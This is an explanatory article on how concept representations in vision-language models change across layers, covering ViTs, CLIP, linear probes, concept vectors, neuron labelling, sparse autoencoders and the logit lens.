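# How concept representations change across network depth in vision-language models

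## Layers, concepts and zero-shot classification

A vision-language model is a neural network that works with images and text together. Some match photographs to captions, and others answer written questions about a picture. In all of them, the image enters as pixel values and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the output of the layer below, and the numbers at the top determine the match or the answer. Along the way, the network comes to represent concepts, which are properties that people can name or recognise, such as "striped", "dog" or "kitchen". A layer's depth is its place in the stack, given either as a layer number or as a fraction from 0 (input) to 1 (output), so layer 6 of 12 and layer 12 of 24 both have depth 0.5.

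Much of the research on depth describes which concepts appear at which layers, but two claims go further. The first is that the layers fall into distinct phases, runs of neighbouring layers that do the same kind of work. The second is that the changes across depth are linked to zero-shot transfer, the ability to handle classes or tasks without training examples for them. Both claims depend on how these networks process an image and on what it means for a concept to "change" between layers.

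### The vision transformer

Most of the image networks discussed here are vision transformers (ViTs). In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a language-processing design that operates on a sequence of tokens, to images with as few changes as possible. Their network cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a text model treats a word. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 × 16, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which the network multiplies by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed width. It then adds a learned position vector so that later layers have access to the patch's location in the image.

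A CLS token (short for "class") joins the 196 patch tokens. It starts from the same learned vector for every image and takes in information from the patches as it moves through the layers. Its final vector represents the whole image. This choice is partly convention, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the final patch tokens works about as well with a retuned learning rate. A study that inspects only the CLS token at a middle layer may therefore miss much of the information in the patch tokens.

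The 197 vectors then pass through a series of blocks, and researchers usually count one block as one layer. ViT-Base has 12 blocks and vectors of 768 numbers, ViT-Large has 24 and 1,024, ViT-Huge 32 and 1,280. A block has two steps. In the attention step, every token receives a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. The weights depend on how well a "query" vector computed from the receiving token matches "key" vectors computed from the others. Next a small two-layer network, the MLP, transforms each token separately. If z is a token's vector and LN is a normalisation that rescales it, the arithmetic is:

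z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

The plus signs matter most for the study of depth, because they mean that each step adds to the token's vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running vector the residual stream. At any point it equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, so in a 12-block ViT the final vector is the starting vector plus 24 additions. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues studied small language models without MLPs, but the addition works the same way in a ViT. In this picture, an activation, the vector that a layer produces for one token of one input, is the stream's value at that layer.

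The vision transformer (ViT) architecture leaves the order in which concepts appear across layers fairly open. In older convolutional networks, an early layer combines only nearby pixels, so large objects can be represented only in later layers. Attention can combine information from across the image in any layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads (the parallel units within an attention step) already spread their weight over most of the image in the lowest layers, while others stayed local, and that the average attention distance grew with depth. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) reports colours in the early layers of trained ViTs and objects in the late ones. A restricted field of view explains this order in convolutional networks, but it cannot explain it in ViTs. The first block of a ViT is still limited to one round of computation.

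### CLIP and the zero-shot rule

A ViT on its own outputs a vector. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which connects that vector with words by training two networks together, one for images and one for text, on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. Each training step compares every image with every caption in a batch of 32,768 pairs, which makes over a billion pairings, of which only 32,768 are correct. The comparison uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Contrastive training raises the cosine similarity of the correct pairs and lowers that of the others.

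Each encoder ends with a learned matrix that projects its output into a shared space, and cosine similarity is computed only between these final vectors. Training therefore does not directly require the image encoder's middle layers to produce representations comparable with text, and whether they do so anyway has to be measured.

Classification then needs no further training. One writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a cat.", runs the texts through the text encoder and the picture through the image encoder, and picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. Take vectors of two numbers in place of the hundreds in a real model:

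- image: (0.6, 0.8)
- "cat": (0.8, 0.6)
- "dog": (1, 0)

All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine is the dot product. For "cat" it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and for "dog" it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60, so the predicted label is "cat". To turn the cosines into probabilities, CLIP divides them by a learned number, the temperature, and applies the softmax function. At a temperature of 0.07, the initial value in CLIP's training, the probability of "cat" is about 99.4%. At a temperature of 1 it would be 59%, but the ranking would be the same.

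The vectors for a real photograph and its caption have a much lower similarity than the 0.96 in the toy example. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a persistent "modality gap", in which image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space. The classification rule still works because it only compares the class texts with one another.

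With this rule, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes. This matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. Putting each class name in the template "A photo of a" raised accuracy by 1.3 points over bare class names, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5.

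"Zero-shot" classification usually refers to recognizing object categories that were absent from a model's training data. Radford and colleagues explicitly use the term more broadly, for classification on datasets from which the model had no training examples. They gathered CLIP's image–caption pairs with 500,000 search queries, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, so the training data surely included many captioned images of cats. CLIP's success on a cat dataset is therefore evidence that it transfers to a new test, but much weaker evidence that it can recognize new concepts.

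The image vector also contains more information than the zero-shot rule uses. Linear classifiers that Radford and colleagues trained on the same image vectors with labelled examples beat the zero-shot rule by 10 to 25 points on most datasets. A concept can be present in CLIP's output and still have little effect on a zero-shot prediction, because the text vector for the class is poorly aligned with the direction that represents the concept.

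### Language models with a vision encoder attached

The other important design feeds images to a language model. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) note that vision encoders are increasingly used as the perceptual backbone of such systems. LLaVA, from 2023, is a well-known example. The vision encoder, often taken from CLIP, turns the image into a set of patch vectors. A small network called the adapter maps each patch vector to a vector of the same width as the language model's word-token vectors. These new vectors go into the input sequence alongside the words of the user's question, and the language model writes its answer one token at a time.

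An image in an adapter-based model therefore passes through two stacks of layers, the image encoder and the language model, so "layer 10" is ambiguous unless the stack is named. The language model produces text instead of choosing a label by cosine similarity, and zero-shot performance means that it handles a task without examples of that task. Applying a finding about depth in CLIP's image encoder to the language model behind an adapter requires separate evidence.

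### Concepts as directions

In the worked example, the choice between "cat" and "dog" depends only on how far the image vector extends along one direction. Most methods in this field use this idea. Subtracting the "dog" vector from the "cat" vector gives that direction, (−0.2, 0.6). The image's dot product with this difference vector is 0.36, which equals the gap between the two cosines.

The linear representation hypothesis extends this to the inside of networks: concepts correspond to directions in activation space. In the version that Sonthalia and colleagues use, one imagines two inputs that differ in a single concept, say a clean carpet and the same carpet dirty. The difference between their activations should be a multiple of one fixed vector v, whichever pair one picks:

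activation(dirty) − activation(clean) = αv

Here α may vary from pair to pair but v may not. That v is the concept direction.

Sonthalia and colleagues tested the final layer of 46 vision encoders on ten kinds of change, including two to three, clean to dirty, and dog to horse. They matched similar images, took the differences between their vectors, and checked whether the differences pointed the same way. Within one kind of picture (only handwritten digits, say, or only raised fingers), the agreement beat a random baseline in 99.1% of tests. When they carried a direction over from one kind of picture to another, it beat the baseline in only 52.2% of tests. This carry-over rate was 99.3% for dog to horse but 18.3% for dry to wet. It also depended on training. For two to three, a CLIP model's direction carried over between all the kinds of picture, while the direction in a ViT trained on class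 labels did not carry over in 8 of 12 cases. Directions can beat a random baseline without agreeing closely. The average cosine for handwritten digits in the label-trained ViT was 0.45, where 1 would mean the differences all pointed the same way.

A stricter version says the whole vector is a sum of one part per concept. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that, under idealised training conditions, a model must have this structure if linear classifiers on its vectors are to work reliably on unseen combinations of familiar concepts. The paper reports that real encoders have this structure only in part, with such sums accounting for 40 to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the vectors, against 12 to 42% for a random baseline.

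Work on language models supports the same conclusion. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features a network uses are represented as directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version almost certainly false for such models but defends the continued use of linear tools. Hardly any result could refute the weak version. Lee and colleagues propose that every claim of linearity name the model, layer, concept and data.

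The mathematical arguments for linear structure in language models apply to the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. If linearity varies with depth, a linear method can miss a concept at a layer that encodes it nonlinearly. The linear representation hypothesis is best treated as a working assumption. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), a study of large vision-language models, uses it this way, assuming that a single linear projection can read out any type of attribute, such as colour or material.

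### What can change with depth

"The concept changes with depth" can mean that the concept becomes easier to read out. The pixels already determine whether a picture shows a dog, so no layer of the encoder adds information about the image, but layers can rearrange that information so that a simple classifier can find it. How easily a concept can be read out also depends on how the researcher frames it. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network trained on the board game Othello, in which linear classifiers for "black" and "white" pieces reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while those for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

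A concept can also stay equally readable while the network encodes it differently. Suppose "striped" lies along (1, 0) at layer 4 and along (0, 1) at layer 8. Classifiers trained separately at each layer score equally well, but the layer-4 classifier fails at layer 8. The residual stream preserves the old direction by default, so a later layer must have written the concept along a new direction and perhaps erased the old one. What counts as a different encoding is partly a choice. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so two networks can differ in all their coordinates and still be equivalent.

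Later layers may also start to use the concept. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, and later layers read them from there. Until a later layer uses a feature, a classifier can detect it even though it has no effect on the output. As Lee and colleagues stress, high classifier accuracy therefore does not show that the model uses a concept. Testing that requires altering the activation and checking whether the output changes accordingly. A report that "colour fades in the late layers" could mean that colour has become harder to detect, that it has moved to another direction, or that the remaining layers no longer use it. Each of these changes requires different evidence and can occur without the others.

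The changes described here occur across the layers of one trained network, with fixed weights, as it processes a single image. Change during training is a separate subject, studied by comparing copies of the network saved as its weights are updated. The word "early" is used for both. Dorszewski and colleagues write that ViTs "tend to learn simpler concepts like colors and patterns early on", but they examined trained models, so "early" there means in the lower layers. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, concepts related to trustworthiness become linearly separable "early" in pre-training. The layer where a concept is found does not show when in training it formed or stopped changing.

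## How to tell that a concept is present at a layer

An activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers, so researchers need a test to establish that a layer contains a concept such as "striped" or "dog". Common tests can give different results for the same layer. Some require only that a classifier can read the concept from the whole activation, while others require that a single unit responds to it. A claim such as "objects appear at layer 9" therefore depends on how "present" is defined.

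### Linear probes

Suppose a researcher wants to test layer 6 of a network for the concept "horse". The researcher collects images with and without horses, runs them through the network and saves the layer-6 activations. A linear probe is a classifier trained on these saved activations, while the network's own weights stay fixed. For an activation z it computes

score = v · z + b

and answers "horse" if the score is positive. The vector v holds one weight for each number in z, and b shifts the threshold. The usual training method is logistic regression. A sigmoid function turns the score into a probability p between 0 and 1, and training looks for the v and b that minimise

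loss = average of −log p over the horse images + average of −log(1 − p) over the others.

The loss on a horse image is about 0.1 if the probe's predicted probability of "horse" is p = 0.9, and 2.3 if p = 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. "Horse" counts as present at layer 6 if the probe beats chance on images outside its training set. Training and testing a probe at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

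The separate test images are essential because a probe can separate almost any two groups of training images, even randomly chosen ones, when each activation contains far more numbers than there are training images. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on a late layer of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, using 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept. All 148 probes classified their training images perfectly.

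Accuracy on new images can also mislead, because a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept, such as the grass in most photographs of horses. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues first trained an ordinary probe for each concept and collected its false positives, such as images without a horse that the probe had labelled "horse". They then trained a new probe with these false positives as its "horse" examples, so its training data contained no labelled horses. On real test images, the new probes reached an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The weight vectors of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two concepts that often share a room.

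The 74% result shows that a probe can do well without examples of its concept, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary probes rely on backgrounds. The false positives are images that the original probe classified as horses, so a probe trained on them would resemble the original even if the original had learned the right direction. For instance, a cow among the false positives gives the new probe information about the shape of a horse.

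Another of the paper's tests avoids this problem. The researchers cut the objects out of the test images and placed them on random backgrounds that did not contain the concept. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1%. The accuracy of probes trained to match the outline of the object fell much less, from 63.3% to 59.0%, so the larger drop cannot be due only to the artificial images confusing the network. In this network, much of what the ordinary probes detected as the object was evidently the background. The exact figures may differ in vision transformers, which the study did not test.

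### Concept activation vectors

A probe's weight vector v can itself serve as the concept direction. Scaled to length 1, it is a concept activation vector (CAV). A simpler recipe needs no classifier and subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it:

v = average(z with concept) − average(z without concept).

To classify a new image with this vector, one places the threshold halfway between the two averages. This method works well with few images, but the vector includes everything that differs between the two groups. If 99 of 100 horse photographs show grass, grass becomes part of the direction, and the one photograph of a horse on a beach hardly changes the average. A classifier can use such counterexamples to correct the direction if it has enough of them. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that classifier-based vectors kept improving with more training images,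 while the difference of averages did not.

A direction also permits a stricter test of presence, which asks whether the rest of the network responds to it. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") starts from the rate at which the output for a class k changes when the activation moves slightly along v:

S(x) = ∇f_k(z) · v.

Here f_k is the part of the network from the chosen layer up to the output for class k, and ∇f_k(z) is its gradient, which measures how sensitive that output is to each number in z. The TCAV score is the share of concept images for which S is positive. A direction unrelated to the class should score about 50%. For the "dog" direction in ResNet-50, the score was about 70% for the dog breeds among the network's thousand classes and close to 50% for most other classes.

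The two definitions can place a concept at different layers. Probe accuracy tends to rise towards the output, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers where moving along the "dog" direction did not favour the dog breeds. They attribute this to directions that separate the images well without matching the concept. If they are right, the layer with the highest probe accuracy can be a poor place to look for the concept direction.

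### Seen yellow and known yellow

Even when a probe finds the intended concept, the concept itself may be ambiguous. "Yellow" may refer to the colour of the pixels or to the usual colour of the object, and in an ordinary photograph of a banana the two coincide. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, separated the two by converting images to grayscale. The images covered 708 kinds of object, each with one of ten typical colours. They also evened out the distribution of brightness in each image, since yellow objects tend to be lighter than blue ones.

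They then trained probes for typical colour at every layer of five vision encoders, including CLIP. All images of a given kind of object were in either the training data or the test data, so to label a grayscale banana "yellow", a probe had to generalise from other yellow things, such as lemons or daffodils. At each encoder's best layer, the probes were right 40 to 44% of the time, compared with 14% for always guessing white, the most common colour. With the original colours they reached roughly 76 to 82%, so visible colour accounts for much of the accuracy of a normal colour probe.

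Chen and colleagues used pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, to test whether some trace of the original colour survived conversion to grayscale. On the converted pictures, a probe for the painted colour barely beat its baseline, while probes for the typical colour stayed well above theirs. The encoders' activations therefore contain information about typical colour that does not come from the colours in the picture.

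This information depends partly on recognising the object. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes to identify the object, then compared the predicted colour with the typical colour of the predicted object, even when that object was wrong. In the later layers of four of the five encoders, the two colours matched in about 55 to 65% of cases. An encoder might represent a banana's yellowness directly, or it might group objects by shape and texture in a way that correlates with colour, since fruit and flowers have different typical colours from tools. The probes cannot distinguish these explanations, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that typical colour can be decoded independently of what the object is.

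A probe can also fail when the concept is present. Chen and colleagues also tested vision encoders after further training as part of an adapter-based model. In one such model, mPLUG-Owl, probes on the retrained encoder recognised objects much less accurately than probes on the original CLIP encoder. Accuracy rose again after the connecting network. That network receives the image only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained the information. It was either in a form that a linear probe cannot read or in differences between patches, which the researchers had removed by averaging across patches before probing.

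Information that a probe can read may also have no effect on what the model does. In PaliGemma, another adapter-based model, probes on the image tokens inside the language model found the typical colour for 43.2% of objects. When asked for the typical colour in words, the model was right for only 4.1%, though some of this gap may come from the way it formats its answers. For Molmo, a third model, the figures were 42.7% for the probe and 44.5% for the answers.

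### One three or several

A concept can also be present several times over. Sonthalia and colleagues, whose test of 46 encoders found directions that often failed to carry over between kinds of picture, give a precise measure of agreement. If Δ_k is the difference between the activations of the k-th matched pair, say a two and a similar three, the consistency of the direction is

DC = average over all pairs k of cos(Δ_k, v₋ₖ),

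where v₋ₖ is the average difference over all pairs except k. Leaving out pair k keeps it from being compared with itself. To compare handwritten digits with raised fingers, one takes the average difference from the digits and measures its cosine with each difference from the fingers.

For "two to three", agreement between different kinds of picture beat the random baseline in only 46.9% of tests, and even when it did, it could be weak. In a CLIP model, consistency was 0.66 within digits and 0.74 within fingers, but only 0.23 to 0.26 between them. Some of the disagreement may come from the pairing, since a handwritten two and the most similar three still differ in slant and stroke. But comparisons within one kind of picture have the same problem and score much higher.

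A model may represent "three" along one direction for pictures of digits and an unrelated direction for pictures of fingers, so whether the concept seems present depends on the test. A probe trained and tested on either kind of picture would find it. A probe trained on both could succeed by combining the two directions, and its accuracy would not reveal that they were separate. A stricter test is to take the direction from one kind of picture and use it to classify another kind. Sonthalia and colleagues also ran this test, and it worked better in models whose directions agreed more. They examined only the final layer, so their results do not show at what depth separate versions of "three" might merge.

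### Naming neurons with CLIP-Dissect

The methods so far start from a concept and search the layer for it. Neuron labelling starts from a single unit and searches for its concept. A neuron here means one of the numbers that a layer computes, or one channel in a convolutional network. Older labelling methods needed images in which people had marked every concept pixel by pixel. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replaced these annotations with CLIP's own judgement of how well a word fits an image. The method needs a set of unlabelled images, a list of candidate words and the network under study, and it has three steps:

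1. CLIP encodes every image and every word. The dot products of the image vectors with the word vectors form the concept-activation matrix P, with one row per image and one column per word.
2. The same images go through the network under study. For each neuron, the method records one number per image, the neuron's average activation over the positions in the image.
3. The neuron receives the word whose column in P best matches its list of activations.

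The method's accuracy depends heavily on how "best matches" is defined in the last step. Each output neuron of a ResNet-50 stands for one class, so its correct label is known. With plain cosine similarity, the method labeled only 15.9% of these neurons correctly, probably because cosine similarity gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng recommend soft weighted pointwise mutual information (SoftWPMI), which uses only the images that activate the neuron most and labeled 95.0% correctly.

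To compute it, one first turns each row of P into probabilities with a softmax function, so that p(t|x) is the probability that CLIP assigns to word t for image x. If B is the set of images that best represent the neuron, the probability that word t fits all of them is the product of the p(t|x). A general word such as "animal" would score well for many neurons, so the measure subtracts a penalty:

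score(t) = log p(t|B) − λ log p(t).

Here p(t) is the average of the same product over all the neurons in the layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a neuron has two top images, and for each of them CLIP gives "animal" a probability of 0.5 and "striped" 0.4. The products are 0.25 and 0.16, so "animal" has the larger product. But if the average product across the layer is 0.20 for "animal" and 0.02 for "striped", then with λ = 1 the comparison is between 0.25/0.20 = 1.25 and 0.16/0.02 = 8, so the neuron gets the label "striped".

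The "soft" part deals with the question of how many images belong in B. Each image gets a probability m(x) of belonging to the set, and the product becomes

p(t|B) = product over all x of [1 + m(x)(p(t|x) − 1)].

An image with m = 0 contributes a factor of 1, and one with m = 1 contributes a factor of p(t|x). In practice, m falls from 0.998 for the neuron's top image to 0.97 for its hundredth, and is 0 for the rest.

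Because CLIP supplies the labels, the method can label a neuron with a concept that none of the images show. Using a set of small pictures without any dogs, it still named the right breed for 46 of 118 output neurons that stand for dog breeds. Hidden neurons have no known right answer, so Oikarinen and Weng judged 500 randomly chosen neurons by eye and found the label a good match for 65.5% on average.

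The method assigns a word to every neuron, even one that responds to nothing in particular, so a layer's labels need a threshold or baseline before they count as evidence. The labels can also be biased in a way that depends on depth. Averaging over positions discards where in the image the neuron responded, which makes local patterns harder to identify. Oikarinen and Weng also report that the method sometimes gives low-level neurons labels that are too high-level. For example, a neuron that responds to a texture could be labelled with the name of an animal that has it. This bias could affect the layer-by-layer results of Dorszewski and colleagues, who labelled ViT neurons with this method.

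### Sparse autoencoders

Labelling neurons works only if each neuron corresponds to a single concept, and many seem not to. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. For example, a well-known neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in its activation space. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If the network uses these, most concepts will be spread over many neurons and most neurons will be polysemantic.

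A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions without being told which concepts to look for. It is a small network trained on the activations x of one layer. Its encoder computes a longer list of numbers z, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The function σ sets negative values to zero. Each number in z is a latent, and each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is its direction. The rebuilt activation x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of directions plus the constant vector b. Training minimises

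loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_i|.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity in z, so that only a few latents are active for any one image. Many recent SAEs keep only the K largest latents, where K is often 32, and set the rest to zero. Under this definition, a concept is present if a latent or small group of latents is active when the concept is in the image. Someone has to work out what each latent represents, usually by looking at the images that activate it most.

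Since the directions come from a second network, the SAE, they might reflect its random starting point more than the model under study. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output vectors of SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, and only the random seed differed. For each pair of SAEs, they matched the latents one to one to maximize total similarity, then averaged the similarity of the matched directions. A value of 1 would mean that both runs had found the same directions. The average was 0.16 for all the latents, but 0.92 for the 512 with the highest average activation in each run, which accounted for about 99% of all activity.

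Concepts that an SAE uses often are likely to turn up again in another run, but rare ones are not. Papadimitriou and colleagues consider this instability mostly harmless because the unstable latents contribute little to the reconstruction. That is true for describing the space as a whole, but a latent for one unusual bird species would have a low average activation even if it mattered a great deal for pictures of that bird. Its absence from a single SAE would be no evidence that the model lacks the concept.

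A stable latent may not match any concept people would recognise. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared latents with human labels. They trained SAEs of several types and sizes on the final CLS vectors of CLIP and of DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without text. The images were photographs of birds with 312 labelled attributes, such as "striped breast", and everyday scenes with 80 labelled kinds of object. For each label, they searched for the latent, or group of up to three latents, whose activity best predicted it.

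Groups of latents did better than single latents, which suggests that SAEs often split one human concept into several parts. For the bird attributes in CLIP, every type of SAE scored well below linear probes trained on the same vectors. Much of the information that a probe can find therefore has no latent of its own. Rare attributes did worst. In one SAE, none of the four images that most activated the latents matched to "purple underparts" showed a bird with purple underparts. In another, the latent for "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball, so SAEs can confuse a concept with its usual setting, just as probes can.

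Klotz and colleagues then tested how latents respond to changes in the images. They used an image generator to produce nearly 3,000 pairs of bird pictures that differed in one attribute, such as a plain or spotted breast, and about 2,500 pairs of scenes with and without a certain object. A latent that represents spots should switch on when the spots appear. Larger SAEs often did worse on this test. In one common type trained on the bird photographs, the match with human labels kept improving up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edited images peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger SAE has more latents, so one is more likely to fit the labels by coincidence. Even untrained SAEs matched the labels better when they were larger, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE from every result. They recommend SAEs of moderate size.

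They also tried some older measures of interpretability on untrained SAEs and on random activations. One popular score, which measures the similarity among images that activate a latent, hardly changed, so a high value is poor evidence that an SAE has found concepts. Both this study and that of Papadimitriou and colleagues used the models' final vectors, so neither shows whether SAEs are as stable, or match human concepts as well, in the middle layers.

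### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no training at all. It applies the model's own output step to a middle layer. At the end of a language model, a normalisation LN rescales the final vector h of a token, and a matrix W with one row per vocabulary entry turns it into a list of scores called logits:

logits = W · LN(h).

The model's output step turns the final layer's vector into a score for each token, and the highest score marks the most likely next token. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. If the vector at an image patch gives a high score to "dog", the concept counts as present in a form that the output step can already decode. This method is plausible because what an early layer adds to the residual stream can survive to the final layer.

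CLIP's image encoder has no vocabulary, but a similar test can use the class names instead. It applies the encoder's final normalisation and projection to the CLS vector from a middle layer, then compares the result with the text vectors of the classes.

A clear positive result from the lens is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because no classifier was trained to find the concept. A negative result shows less, because the lens can miss a concept that a probe would find. In the earlier example, the text vector for "cat" was (0.8, 0.6) and the one for "dog" was (1, 0). Suppose that at some middle layer all cat pictures have the vector (0.9, 0.1) and all dog pictures have (0.9, −0.1). For a cat picture, the dot product is 0.78 with "cat" and 0.90 with "dog". For a dog picture, it is 0.66 with "cat" and 0.90 with "dog". The lens therefore labels both "dog", although a linear probe that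 checks the sign of the second number would separate them perfectly. The layer distinguishes cats from dogs, but along a direction that the output step does not yet use correctly.

A concept that first appears in the logit lens at layer 20 may have been present since layer 8 in another form. One can train a small correction for each layer that maps its vectors into the final layer's form, but this correction is a kind of probe and, like any probe, can pick up features that merely accompany the concept. The lens also cannot show a concept that has no word in the vocabulary, and it always ranks some word highest, whether or not the layer represents that word's concept.

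### Whether neurons need decomposing

The case for SAEs rests on the belief that single neurons are mostly unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this belief was a mistake. Cammarata had helped find some of the original evidence for it in InceptionV1, an early convolutional image network. The essay reinterprets that evidence and adds new experiments.

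In InceptionV1, a car feature famously seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Researchers took this for superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons for later layers to read. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination. The neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to a news report on the essay (Newsroom America, 2026).

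Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the new one. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a large version had several for different kinds of car. They did not combine unrelated concepts, as the superposition hypothesis predicts for a network with too few neurons. If the same holds elsewhere, a small network may lack a neuron for a concept because it has one for a broader concept instead.

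Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Counted this way, about 90% had one main function, often with related offshoots, and another 7% had two related functions. Cammarata attributes the offshoots to how neurons grow during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons in a language model are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely.

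If this is right, an SAE is unnecessary because the network's original units are already readable. An SAE also replaces the network with an approximation whose rarer features change from one training run to the next.

Defenders of SAEs have several answers, one of which concerns the essay's evidence. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. The news report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. The essay's main evidence for vision comes from a convolutional network, and the improvements that made its neurons legible may not do the same for a ViT.

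A layer can have readable neurons and still use superposition. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which people often treat as the same idea. Polysemanticity is an observation about what single neurons respond to, while superposition is a hypothesis about how a network fits many concepts into few dimensions. Even if every neuron in a layer responded to one clear concept, the layer could still represent further concepts as combinations of neurons, which a full list of neuron labels would not include.

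A computation that uses many neurons may be hard to follow even if each neuron is easy to describe. Tigges and colleagues found that one model could run on the strongest 7.8% of the neurons they tested with only a 2.9% rise in its loss, a measure of prediction error. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in 23 models of different sizes. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token grew about twentyfold.

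The residual stream has no neurons in Cammarata's sense. Those neurons are the hidden units inside the MLPs (or the channels of a convolutional network), where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. The residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, and Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can rotate all of it without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful. A researcher can read an MLP's neurons to find out what it adds at layer 8, but needs probes, SAEs or another method that looks for directions to find out what the stream contains after that layer, including everything that earlier layers wrote.

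## How to tell that two layers hold the same concept

Measuring the cosine between probe directions can completely fail to show that two layers hold the same concept. For example, in a network whose activations have only two numbers, "striped" might lie along (1, 0) at layer 4 and "spotted" along (0.8, 0.6). If the layers in between rotate every activation by 90 degrees, which turns (x, y) into (−y, x), then at layer 8 "striped" lies along (0, 1) and "spotted" along (−0.6, 0.8). For each concept, the cosine between the layer 4 and layer 8 directions is 0.

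The cosine between "striped" at layer 4 and "striped" at layer 8 is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, the same as for two unrelated directions. "Spotted" also has a cosine of 0 between the two layers. But the cosine between "striped" and "spotted" is 0.8 at both layers. The image representations have rotated along with the concept directions, so the similarity between any two images is the same at both layers.

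Directions with a high cosine similarity can also represent different concepts. Suppose (1, 0) separates striped surfaces from plain ones at layer 4, and later layers add to that direction whenever a zebra appears. At layer 8 the direction is still (1, 0), but it may be better at separating zebras from horses than striped shirts from plain ones. Cosine similarity also requires both layers to have the same width, as they do in the residual stream of a ViT but often don't in convolutional networks.

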